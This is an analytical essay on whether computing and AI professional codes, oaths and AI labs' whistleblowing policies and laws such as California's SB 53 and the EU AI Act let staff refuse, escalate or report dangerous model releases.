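An employee's report can also change how a company behaves later. In a 2017 study, the accounting researcher Jaron Wilde examined companies whose employees had filed retaliation complaints after raising financial concerns. He found that these companies became less likely to misreport their accounts than similar companies without such complaints, and that the difference lasted at least two years. A complaint may therefore deter later fraud even if the employee loses her case. However, the companies may have been at their worst when the employees complained, and might have improved anyway.

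Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied employees' internal reports of wrongdoing, using records from a firm that runs hotlines for more than 900 listed American companies. Companies whose employees used the hotlines more tended to face fewer lawsuits and pay smaller settlements over the following years. One might expect the opposite, since a company with more wrongdoing should receive more reports.

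The most likely explanation is that employees use a hotline when they think managers will listen, and that managers who listen fix problems before they reach a court. If so, the hotline itself may account for only part of the benefit. One of Enron's own vice-presidents gave its managers a detailed warning four months before the bankruptcy, and a better procedure for warnings would not have made Lay want to act on it.

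## What do computing and machine-learning codes ask of individuals, and do codes change behaviour?

An auditor's refusal to give an opinion has force because the law requires one, but no law requires a computing professional's approval before an AI lab releases a model or uses it internally. A computing code can therefore constrain a lab only by changing what its staff choose to do, and the evidence that codes do this is mixed.

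### What the codes demand

Five codes are especially relevant to people who build AI. The Association for Computing Machinery, ACM (2018), and IEEE, which filed a court brief in the BART engineers' case, each have one. Both are worldwide societies that anyone in the field can choose to join. ACM and IEEE's Computer Society (ACM/IEEE-CS) also published a joint code in 1999, the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*. The other two codes are from the British Computer Society, BCS (2022), and NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences.

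| Code | Duty to refuse | Duty to escalate | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | Her own ethical judgement should decide whether she takes on an assignment | Report any signs of risks that might cause harm | Whistleblowing "may be necessary" if leaders do not act |
| IEEE | No specific clause | Promptly disclose dangers to the public, without saying to whom | The same clause |
| ACM/IEEE-CS | Approve software only with good grounds for believing it is safe | Tell the employer or client about serious problems | Disclose dangers to "appropriate persons or authorities" |
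| BCS | No specific clause | Explain the likely risks when instructions conflict with her judgement | None for dangers, though she must tell BCS if another member breaches the code |
| NeurIPS | None for products | Describe likely harms in the paper | None for dangers; breaches of the code should go to the conference's hotline |

In the earlier example, a researcher's tests show that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the joint code, she may approve software only if she has good grounds to believe it is safe, so she may not approve this model. She should also disclose the danger to her employer and possibly to an outside authority. Requiring good grounds makes the joint code better suited to AI than the engineers' clause on refusing to seal plans, which applies only when a plan breaches an existing standard. But the joint code qualifies nearly all its clauses with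 "as appropriate", so she still has to decide what is appropriate.

The ACM code gives her a clear duty to escalate and a much weaker duty to report outside her organisation. She may need to report externally if her leaders do nothing, but under the code she should first assess the situation carefully, since misguided reports can do harm. Her test results are confidential, and the code allows her to disclose them only to appropriate authorities, and only if they are evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code itself. She could argue that releasing the model would breach the code's clause on avoiding harm, but she would have to make that argument herself, probably without seeing all the evidence her managers have.

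Another ACM clause, unusually relevant to release decisions, calls for "extraordinary care" with the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must reassess them frequently as people use it, "or it should not be deployed". A lab that keeps testing a model after release could reasonably say that it complies, despite the clause's strict wording.

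BCS requires the least of the engineer. Its code "governs the conduct of the individual, not the nature of the business". If her manager tells her to clear the model, she must point out the likely risks and consequences, but the code does not cover what she should do if he repeats the instruction. She may disclose confidential information only with her employer's permission or when legislation requires it, so a law that merely permits disclosure does not seem to be enough. BCS members must also support colleagues who blow the whistle in good faith, which is odd given how narrow this exception is. A member who also belongs to ACM cannot rely on ACM's broader exception, because BCS does not let members use another body's code to weaken its own.

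Some clauses apply to an engineer's superiors. Under the joint code, managers may not ask a software engineer to breach the code, and they may not punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project. ACM says it is unacceptable for leaders to set up processes that deliberately or negligently violate its code. An executive who belongs to ACM and approves a dangerous release could therefore personally breach the code, much as the hospital chief executive John Roylance breached his duties as a doctor. But unlike the General Medical Council, ACM does not issue licences that it could take away.

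### What happens to people who breach them

| Code | Whom it binds | Strongest sanction | Example of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | Members | Expulsion | A professor lost his membership in 2021 for corrupting peer review |
| IEEE | Members | Expulsion | A five-year suspension in 2023 for harassment |
| ACM/IEEE-CS | Anyone who claims or aspires to be a software engineer | None named | None under the code itself |
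| BCS | Members | Expulsion | A pledge to act after the Post Office Horizon inquiry |
| NeurIPS | Authors, reviewers and organisers | Rejection of the paper | One main-track paper rejected in 2021, before the present code |

The joint code covers the most people and has no penalty. The societies can punish only their own members, and a member can resign.

ACM receives very few complaints under its code. It has roughly 100,000 members and received 5–10 complaints a year between 2018 and early 2023, according to its magazine, Communications of the ACM. Of these, 2–5 a year were within the code's scope and had enough evidence to investigate. The first study of Australia's compulsory reporting law for health practitioners found a much higher rate, about 180 reports per 100,000 practitioners a year, though the two systems cover different conduct and the law required the Australian reports.

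ACM's enforcement procedure also makes it unlikely that the society would judge a release decision. A complaint must normally arrive within 180 days of the alleged breach. The society's chief executive and the chair of its ethics committee can decline any complaint, including one in which another organisation has "a more substantial interest" or one already under litigation or government investigation. A serious complaint about an AI lab would probably fit one of these descriptions. If a case reaches a hearing before ACM's council, a penalty requires the votes of three-quarters of all council members.

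The best-known recent case concerned misconduct in peer review, not unsafe products. In June 2021, ACM's council unanimously expelled a professor of computer engineering who had leaked reviewers' names and scores to his student and arranged favourable reviews of the student's paper. Communications of the ACM's *Upholding ACM's Principles* reports that he had also pressed the student to publish after the student worried that the results were wrong or falsified. ACM barred him from publishing in its journals and conference proceedings until 2036, which is a heavy penalty for an academic. SIGCHI, ACM's group for researchers who study how people use computers, lists other penalties that also matter mainly to academics, such as bans from conferences and from ever receiving an award. These penalties would have little effect on a lab engineer who doesn't publish.

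IEEE's bylaws (IEEE, 2022) allow it to expel, suspend or censure members, or to remove a senior grade of membership. IEEE Spectrum's *Notice to Membership* (2023) announced a member's five-year suspension for breaching the code's clause on harassment. This case, too, concerned how he had treated people, not what he had built.

BCS faced a harder test over Horizon, the faulty accounting software that led the UK's Post Office to prosecute hundreds of innocent branch managers. Before the 2024 general election, BCS promised that once the public inquiry ended, it would revoke the chartered status of any member found in breach of its code, according to Business Biscuit's *Strike off unethical tech bosses, professional body urges next government*. The software audit firm Engprax, which was campaigning against BCS at the time, doubted that much would come of the promise. Its *Horizon IT Scandal*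 (2024) reported that only one person involved was on record as having lost a professional status or qualification under threat of discipline. Prosecutions based on Horizon evidence had begun more than twenty years earlier, so even a determined professional society would have acted far too late to protect anyone.

### When IEEE helped members who objected

A professional society can also support a member against her employer, which may matter more to her than the threat of expulsion. IEEE did this for about two decades. In 1978, it set up a committee to discipline members and to help those whose jobs were at risk because they had followed the code. It supported Virginia Edgerton, an engineer who lost her job after trying to fix a problem that a new police dispatch system was causing in New York's emergency call system. It later backed Salvador Castro, whose employer fired him after he found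 a defect in an infant incubator and pressed the company to correct it. A volunteer with medical engineering experience first checked that Castro's concern had merit, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*.

IEEE opened an ethics hotline in 1996 and closed it within about two years. A former president argued in 1998 that IEEE "should not be involved in employer-employee ethical disputes", and in 2005 the board made that position a rule. IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute* recounts this history. Former members of the ethics committees wrote it in 2017 while campaigning to restore the service, and they said the board had never published its reasons. Possible reasons include the risk of lawsuits when a society takes sides in a dismissal, and the fact that many IEEE members are themselves managers.

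Even when IEEE offered support, it did not usually save the member's job. The help came after the dismissal, and in Castro's case the company had already refused to fix the flaw. But an engineer has more reason to object if she knows that a respected body will examine her evidence and speak for her.

### Conference codes govern papers

NeurIPS is much closer to AI labs' work than the older societies are, since many of the labs' researchers publish there. In April 2023 it adopted a code of ethics that sets expectations for authors, reviewers and organisers (NeurIPS, 2023). The code covers matters such as consent, privacy and possible misuse. Under the code, models with a high risk of misuse should be released with safeguards that control who uses them and how.

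The conference can enforce this clause only by refusing to present the work. If a lab never submits a paper about a model, the code does not apply to that model. If it submits one and NeurIPS rejects it, the lab can publish the paper on its own website and release the model the same day. NeurIPS has even less control over a lab's internal use of a model, since reviewers see only what authors choose to send them. NeurIPS's *Code of Conduct Procedures* provides stronger penalties, including a ban on submitting papers and a report to the offender's institution, but these are for misconduct by people taking part in NeurIPS activities.

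The conference has real power over the papers submitted to it, because authors want them accepted. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes how the conference used that power two years before the code. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or about 3%, for ethical concerns. The organisers accepted eight papers on condition that the authors dealt with the concerns, and all eight eventually appeared. They rejected one paper in the main track because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time. A paper in a separate track for datasets was also rejected, partly on ethical grounds.

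So the reviews changed a few papers, as the organisers intended. The organisers called the process "educational, not prohibitive". NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) also emphasised feedback and reserved rejection for rare and gross violations. After the code took effect, reviewers flagged 502 of 13,321 papers, according to NeurIPS (2023). They marked 53 of those in the main track as possible failures to comply with the code.

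The 2021 figures also show how hard it is for qualified people to agree on what counts as an ethical problem. The organisers sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random choices would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the committees did better than chance, but not by enough for an author to predict what would happen to her paper. If colleagues read a code this differently, it can't give them a common standard.

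Public embarrassment adds little pressure. *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Ethics Reviewers* (Hyland and Moss, 2026) explains that NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged submissions, and researchers whose papers are accepted decide whether to publish their ethics reviews. This protects researchers from unfair suspicion, but outsiders can't tell whether a particular lab's work keeps raising concerns.

### A software licence that few people wanted

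Some American engineers hoped to solve the enforcement problem by licensing people who write safety-critical software. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. ACM opposed licensing in 1999, arguing that it was premature and would not make software more reliable, because nobody yet agreed on what engineers must know to guarantee safe software. Other engineers, including many in IEEE, kept working on a national licensing exam.

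NCEES, the council of state licensing boards, introduced that exam in 2013. In its first five sittings, 81 people took it, in a country with more than a million software developers. NCEES held the exam for the last time in April 2019.

The industrial exemption covered most developers, and few customers or regulators asked for a licence, so the low numbers do not mean that developers had rejected a code of ethics. The exam created a qualification but did not reserve any work for people who held it. A voluntary licence for AI evaluators would probably fail in the same way unless a law or contract required a licensed person's approval.

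### Did the ACM code change developers' answers?

Even an unenforced code might influence people who want to do the right thing. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of it. They told the rest only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

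Participants then read 11 scenarios adapted from online forums, news stories and an earlier study. For each one, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on any scenario, among either students or professionals.

Two scenarios resembled real scandals. One was about writing software that would detect an emissions test and cheat on it, as Volkswagen's did. The other was about taking an employer's data home, as in a dispute between the self-driving car companies Waymo and Uber. The percentages below come from the study's response counts.

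| Chosen action | Students shown the code | Other students | Professionals shown the code | Other professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the test-cheating software | 17% | 21% | 43% | 38% |
| Copy work data to a personal drive | 0% | 3% | 10% | 11% |

About 40% of the professionals said they would build the cheating software, so they were not simply giving the answer that sounded best. But in the data scenario, nearly everyone made the safer choice without the code, so the code could do little to increase that share.

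The finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that the code had no effect, because the groups were small, with 49 professionals in one and 56 in the other. If about half of the people without the code would choose a given action, a study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 27 percentage points. For the students, it would have to be about 35 points. These figures ignore the stricter threshold that the researchers rightly used because they were running many tests, so the study's real sensitivity was lower. It would have missed a true effect of 10 points more than four times out of five. Detecting an effect of that size reliably would take roughly 390 people in each group.

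In a scenario about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals shown the code chose the first of the two actions, compared with 59% of those who weren't. That gap of about 12 points could easily be chance, since this result alone is compatible with anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 31. The study is good evidence that showing developers the ACM code does not greatly change their answers, but it can't rule out a modest, worthwhile effect.

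The researchers told both groups that the company had high standards, so the comparison also understates what a code might do for people who had heard nothing about ethics. Only 39 of the 105 professionals already knew that ACM had a code. Reading a short version for a few minutes may influence people less than years of training and having colleagues who take the code seriously.

Another weakness is that hypothetical answers probably make people look braver than they are. The participants had no manager to disappoint and no salary to lose by refusing. The researchers had first tried interviewing people about their own ethical decisions, but the interviewees were reluctant to discuss them. In the real Volkswagen case, engineers did object to management but did not take their concerns to the authorities.

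The researchers also asked whether the students recognised any news stories. None of the 19 who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal had agreed to build the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. This wasn't a randomised comparison, so the students who knew about Volkswagen may have been more interested in ethics to begin with. Another possible explanation is that a story about what happened to a particular company is more memorable than a principle.

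### Oaths and reminders

Larger experiments have found that a promise can change behaviour, at least when a person makes it just before a choice. A well-known early paper, published in 2012, reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. Later experiments, some by the same researchers, failed to reproduce the effect, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found evidence of fabricated data.

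Janis Zickfeld and colleagues ran a much bigger test, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. They recruited 21,506 people in the UK and the United States to play a game in which they earned real money, reported their income for tax, and could keep more by under-reporting it. Some played without an oath, while the others first took one of 21 honesty oaths that 44 experts had helped propose and select.

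Ten of the 21 oaths raised tax compliance by a statistically significant 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective one nearly halved evasion. Neither the experts nor members of the public correctly predicted which oaths would work best, so a professional society that writes an oath for AI researchers should test it before assuming it will help.

Zickfeld and colleagues tested each oath on nearly 1,000 people on average, so they could detect effects that a study the size of McNamara's would probably have missed. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. The tax game also favoured the oaths more than McNamara's task did, because everyone knew which answer was honest and the promise was about exactly that answer. A researcher deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough may be honest and still not know what her promise requires.

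Dutch banking offers a test in a real profession. Since 2015, Dutch law has required bank employees to swear an oath that includes putting customers' interests first. Unlike most such oaths, it is enforced by a disciplinary system that can fine employees or ban them from banking for up to three years. In *The Banker's oath and financial advice* (2023), Utz Weitzel and Michael Kirchler audited 201 Dutch financial advisers who had sworn the oath. Whether reminding advisers of the oath affected their advice depended on the kind of reminder.

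All 201 advisers had taken the oath, so a comparison of reminders cannot show how they would have behaved without taking it. It does suggest that a promise made years ago may have little influence on a busy day unless people are reminded of it. An AI lab could easily put a reminder on the form where evaluators record their conclusions about a model.

### What reviews of business codes found

Researchers have studied companies' own codes of conduct far more than professional codes. Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz reviewed 79 empirical studies in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (2008).

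| Finding | Share of the 79 studies |
|---|---|
| The code was effective | 35% |
| No significant relationship | 33% |
| A weak relationship | 16% |
| Mixed results | 14% |
| The code was counterproductive | One study |

A count like this gives a small, poor study as much weight as a large, careful one, and the studies defined both "code" and "effective" in different ways. Many relied on employees' own accounts of their behaviour. Companies with good managers may be more likely to write a code and to behave well anyway, so the code may have contributed little to some of the positive results.

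Jennifer Kish-Gephart and colleagues (2010) addressed part of this problem in a meta-analysis of three decades of research on unethical choices at work. After controlling for other features of the organisation, they found that having a code had no detectable effect, but enforcing one was associated with fewer unethical choices. This is discouraging for computing, where professional societies rarely enforce their codes and never seem to do so over an unsafe product.

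Employers also have a reason to support business codes, which they write partly to protect themselves from theft, bribery and lawsuits. They reward staff who comply. They have the opposite incentive when a professional code tells an employee to oppose their plans. Results from business codes may therefore overstate how likely a professional code is to make a researcher object to a profitable release.

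### From one person's choice to a lab's decision

None of these studies measured whether an organisation changed a decision. In the tax game, each player settled the outcome alone by reporting honestly or not, and a financial adviser likewise gives her own advice. McNamara's participants answered for a fictional company, so no manager could overrule them or give the work to someone else. A researcher at a lab controls her own work but not the release, which is up to an executive.

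In the earlier illustration, 20 people could do a job. Assuming they decide independently, if an oath as effective as the best in the tax game raised each person's probability of refusing from 50% to 58.5%, the chance that all 20 refuse would still be only about 1 in 45,000. If the oath instead raised each person's probability of reporting from 5% to 13.5%, the chance of at least one report would rise from 64% to about 95%. Nobody knows whether an oath would have an effect this large on people who could lose their jobs, but even a modest effect could make a report much more likely while barely changing the chance that everyone refuses.

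To measure how codes affect organisations, researchers would need to compare many similar decisions, some by companies whose staff followed a code and some by companies whose staff did not. But only a handful of labs train the most capable models, each release differs from the last, and outsiders rarely learn who objected beforehand. A lab could help by recording every serious objection and the decision that followed, but it would have little reason to publish a record that made it look reckless.

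### What practitioners feel able to do

Interviews don't measure effects well, but they can show where people think their objections get stuck. For *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21. Participants easily recognised ethical problems, from ordinary bugs to military uses and the existence of whole industries, but had much more trouble resolving them. Some depended on their salary or on a work visa, and their employers' incentives often worked against fixing the problems. Even engineers in relatively strong positions often lacked the power to get a concern resolved.

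That finding counts against the idea that developers mainly need a clearer code. Widder and colleagues concluded that efforts to improve ethics should help engineers build collective power as well as spot problems. A shared code might help if it gave colleagues a reason to object together, although the professional engineers' society forbade its members from taking collective action for decades.

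Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). The engineers often saw the questions in responsible-AI guidelines as outside their responsibility or beyond their ability to answer. Different people make and assemble the components of an AI system, so someone who makes one component may not know how others will use it, and someone who assembles the product may not know how the components work. If a lab's staff divide the work in the same way, each of them could follow a code conscientiously without anyone asking whether the whole model is safe to release.

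People whose job is to raise ethical concerns have difficulties too. Sanna Ali and colleagues studied such workers at technology companies in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). The workers struggled to get attention when everyone around them was trying to launch a product. Their companies rewarded progress on numerical targets, but ethical problems were hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on to influence other teams. Raising an issue was personally risky, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

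These three studies relied on volunteers, and people with frustrating experiences may be more willing to talk. All are from 2023, and none focused on the labs that train the most capable models. Lab researchers with rare skills may find another job more easily than most of the engineers interviewed, which should make objecting less frightening. But many also hold company shares that could be worth far more than their salaries, and a researcher who leaves over one release loses access to the evidence about the next.

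## What do AI labs' policies and the law let staff do, and what do they oblige them to do?

A researcher who worries about a release can use her employer's reporting procedure or go to a government agency without resigning, and lab policies and several recent laws protect her if she does. Those policies and laws require much less of her than they permit, and none of them expressly requires her to refuse work.

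### Following a concern through OpenAI's policy

Suppose the researcher who found that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon works at OpenAI. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy of January 12 (OpenAI, 2026) separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, including intentionally breaking OpenAI's rules on developing, testing and using AI safely. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that a model could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include weak safeguards against a known risk and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework.

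| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, security investigators or the anonymous Integrity Line | Colleagues and managers in normal discussions, or Compliance and the Integrity Line at any time |
| Deadlines | OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within 2 business days and normally gives an update within 30 days | None |
| What the company examines | Whether someone broke the law or a policy | Whether the right people made the decision with enough information |
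| Who else may hear of it | The board's audit committee | Senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |

The researcher's concern fits the second column best, so she can't rely on a deadline. If the release is two weeks away, the model could be public before Compliance finishes its review.

The review also has a narrow purpose. Compliance consults experts on the subject and checks two things: that the decision belongs to the people who are taking it, and that they know enough to take it. OpenAI does not regard this as a formal investigation. If the executives have never seen the researcher's results, the review could matter a great deal, because Compliance can send the results to them. At Thiokol, the engineers' first recommendation never reached the NASA officials who gave final approval, and a procedure like this one might have got it to them.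 But if the executives have read her results and think the safeguards are good enough, Compliance can conclude that the right people have decided and close the matter.

When a safety or security concern reaches OpenAI's board, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide how to respond. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made this a condition of OpenAI's restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors it. No executive at Thiokol or Boeing worked under such a rule. However, the policy doesn't give the researcher the right to take her concern to the directors herself.

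OpenAI "expects" staff to report possible misconduct to the company, but "asks" them to raise safety concerns that ordinary discussion has not resolved. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) had already described speaking up about misconduct as a responsibility. The company therefore comes close to requiring staff to escalate misconduct, but only encourages them to escalate a danger that breaks no rule. Managers have a firmer duty, since OpenAI expects them to pass concerns on promptly.

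The policy protects anyone who refuses to take part in misconduct. It may also imply a duty to refuse, because an employee who knowingly helped to break a safety policy would be committing misconduct herself. But the policy doesn't help the researcher if the release complies with the Preparedness Framework and she only thinks it too dangerous. In such cases OpenAI asks staff to consider whether the decision was well-intentioned and well-reasoned, and adds that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

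Staff can go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company first, but they have less freedom to talk to journalists. In a statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) said that its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

### What the AI Whistleblower Initiative found missing

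The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises people at AI labs, reviewed OpenAI's three-page Raising Concerns Policy from 2024 and sent the company 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that the new 13-page version at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy when the recommendations arrived, so they may have had little influence on the changes.

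AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive that any leading lab had published, but it found serious gaps. An employee who disagrees with the outcome cannot appeal or go directly to the board's safety committee. The policy leaves unclear how independent Compliance is from the executives, and whether an employee could go to court to enforce the promise not to retaliate, beyond what the law already guarantees. AIWI also praised the new deadlines but did not mention that they apply only to misconduct.

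Reporting internally can be riskier than going straight to a regulator. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites SEC figures showing that about 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first raised their concern inside the company, but that such people accounted for 95% of documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different groups, so a ratio calculated from them could be quite different from the true one. If they described the same group, people who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went directly to the SEC (0.95/0.75 divided by 0.05/0.25). A higher risk for internal reporters is plausible, because an employer can't punish a report it doesn't know about.

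The researcher's managers are the people who can most easily delay the release, but telling them exposes her.

### Anthropic's policy on breaches of its own safety framework

Anthropic published its *RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy* in December 2025 and updated it in February 2026. The policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic deals with other wrongdoing under separate policies, which, according to AIWI, it had not published by December 2025. However, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* mentions a whistleblowing and anti-retaliation policy for employees.

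Anthropic's policy lists reporting suspected noncompliance among employees' responsibilities, so a researcher there who believes she has seen a breach of the RSP and doesn't report it is neglecting part of her job. This is the clearest duty to escalate at either company, but only Anthropic can enforce it, and its executives seem unlikely to discipline someone for failing to accuse them.

An employee has to make a formal report to start the procedure. Informal contact, such as a worried message to a colleague, does not count. This gives the company a definite record of who reported what and when, but someone who has raised a concern informally could wrongly believe she has reported it. Staff can report anonymously through a system run by an outside company, NAVEX.

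By default, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer investigates reports, but those about the officer's own conduct go to the company's president. In December 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. The officer and the chief executive decide together whether Anthropic's assessment of a model's risks is adequate. A researcher who reports that they approved a poor assessment could therefore be asking the officer to investigate his own decision, unless she frames her report as a complaint about him.

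The board receives quarterly updates on reports, so a director can notice a pattern that no single report would reveal. An officer who dismissed a serious report would also know that the board might ask about it. The updates are less useful for stopping a particular release, because a report filed just after one update could wait almost three months for the next.

Anthropic also protects employees who refuse work they believe would breach the RSP, and they don't have to prove they are right. Allan McDonald had no such promise when he refused to sign the Challenger launch recommendation. But refusing doesn't stop the work if a colleague, or one of Anthropic's models, can do it instead.

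Both the duty and the protection depend on what the RSP requires. Some requirements are definite enough that any informed employee could recognise a breach. For example, executives need the approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to go ahead if their case for doing so depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. Many other requirements depend on judgement. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer consider an assessment adequate, their decision may comply with the policy even if an employee is right to think it a bad one.

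Anthropic can also change its RSP without breaking it. The version it put into effect in July 2026 was numbered 3.4. An employee who refuses work because it violates an earlier version may have no protection under the current one.

### The labs that have published less

AIWI, which campaigns for AI labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not done so by late January 2026. Its campaign page, *AI Companies*, reports that these labs do disclose having such policies. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a Google DeepMind researcher has a duty to escalate a concern, or who would receive it. AIWI acknowledges that a published policy can still be weak, but argues that an unpublished one can hide inadequate protections.

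No lab in AIWI's comparison publishes regular figures on how many reports it receives or what it does about them. Anthropic has promised to monitor how well its system works and have outsiders review it, but this does not commit it to publishing the results.

Staff may not know much more than outsiders do about their company's reporting system. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading labs, and found that many did not know about the system or did not understand it. Some suspected a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One former insider said managers automatically learned when someone took whistleblowing training. AIWI campaigns on this subject, and people with bad experiences are probably more willing to talk to it, so the interviews can't show how common these views are.

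### Whom California's SB 53 protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power, with extra rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include deaths or injuries after a lab loses control of a model or someone steals its weights. The definition clearly covers a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but probably not an engineer who works on training speed and happens to see the test results.

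The company may not punish a covered employee, or use a contract to silence her, for reporting what she has reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from the company's activities because of a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. These protections cover reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to journalists.

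A risk counts as catastrophic only if a model could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The researcher in the example could probably meet this test, but a colleague who feared that a model would give dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, probably couldn't.

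The law's limit to covered employees could make a report much less likely. In the earlier illustration, 20 people each had a 5% chance of reporting, so the chance of at least one report was about 64%. If the law protects only five of them and the others stay silent, that chance falls to about 23%.

The limit matters less if the company has broken the law. An older California statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a breach of state or federal law, whether to the government or to someone inside the company with authority to deal with it. It also protects an employee who refuses to do anything that would break the law. The training engineer is therefore protected if she reports a violation of SB 53, even if she is not a covered employee. She has much less protection if she reports a danger that doesn't involve a breach of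 the law.

Companies above the revenue threshold must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and must tell officers and directors about reports and its responses at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused in a report must not receive the updates about it. AIWI noted that OpenAI did not explicitly promise the monthly and quarterly updates in its policy, though it may provide them in practice. The policy doesn't restrict the anonymous channel to certain jobs, so OpenAI seems to offer it more widely than the law requires.

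### When a broken promise becomes a legal breach

SB 53's most useful provision for staff may be its requirement that a developer above the revenue threshold write, publish and comply with a safety framework. If the developer doesn't, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also prohibits the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

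Suppose a lab's framework promises that outside experts will test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons before it is released, and executives skip the test to meet a deadline. Before 2026, breaking that promise was not in itself illegal. It now violates state law, and an employee could report the violation without having to show that anyone might die. If she refused her manager's request to prepare the untested model for release, she could argue that section 1102.5 protected her, though courts have not yet settled how far that protection extends.

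OpenAI's policy lists failure to follow the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, and it sets no deadline for responding to such reports. If the failure also breaks California law, it counts as misconduct under the same policy, and misconduct reports normally get an update within 30 days. An employee reporting such a failure would therefore do well to describe it as a breach of law.

SB 53 also covers a company's internal use of its own models, which outsiders can rarely observe. The company's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from this use, and the company must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of those risks. An employee who knows a summary is false therefore has something specific to report, even if the public doesn't know the model exists.

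Linking a framework to the law gives a lab's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, because precise ones are easier to break. It would be hard to prove, for example, that a company breached a commitment to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A company can also revise its framework, provided that it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

The penalty is also small. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest labs it is a far smaller share. A company would probably worry more about the publicity and a state investigation.

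SB 53 requires the company itself to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An employee who knows that her employer has missed a deadline may report it, but the law does not require her to.

### What European law adds

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models there to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms the models could cause. The European Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

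The Code's safety chapter calls for companies to promote a healthy "risk culture" and lists signs of one. Staff should be able to challenge decisions about systemic risk, and those who assess the risks should be independent enough to avoid bias. The company should remind staff of its whistleblower policy every year and should not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks. These are examples of good practice more than strict rules, and the Code does not require staff to report anything.

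The EU's whistleblowing directive is stronger because it takes effect through national law. Since August 2, 2026, it has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Whistleblowers can also go straight to an authority. The European AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, has accepted anonymous reports online since November 2025.

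The directive is broader than SB 53. It covers employees in any job, as well as contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff. It can also protect someone who goes to the media, which the American laws discussed here generally don't. OpenAI explains in an appendix for European staff that this protection applies in limited circumstances, such as when nobody acted on an earlier report in time or when the public faces imminent danger.

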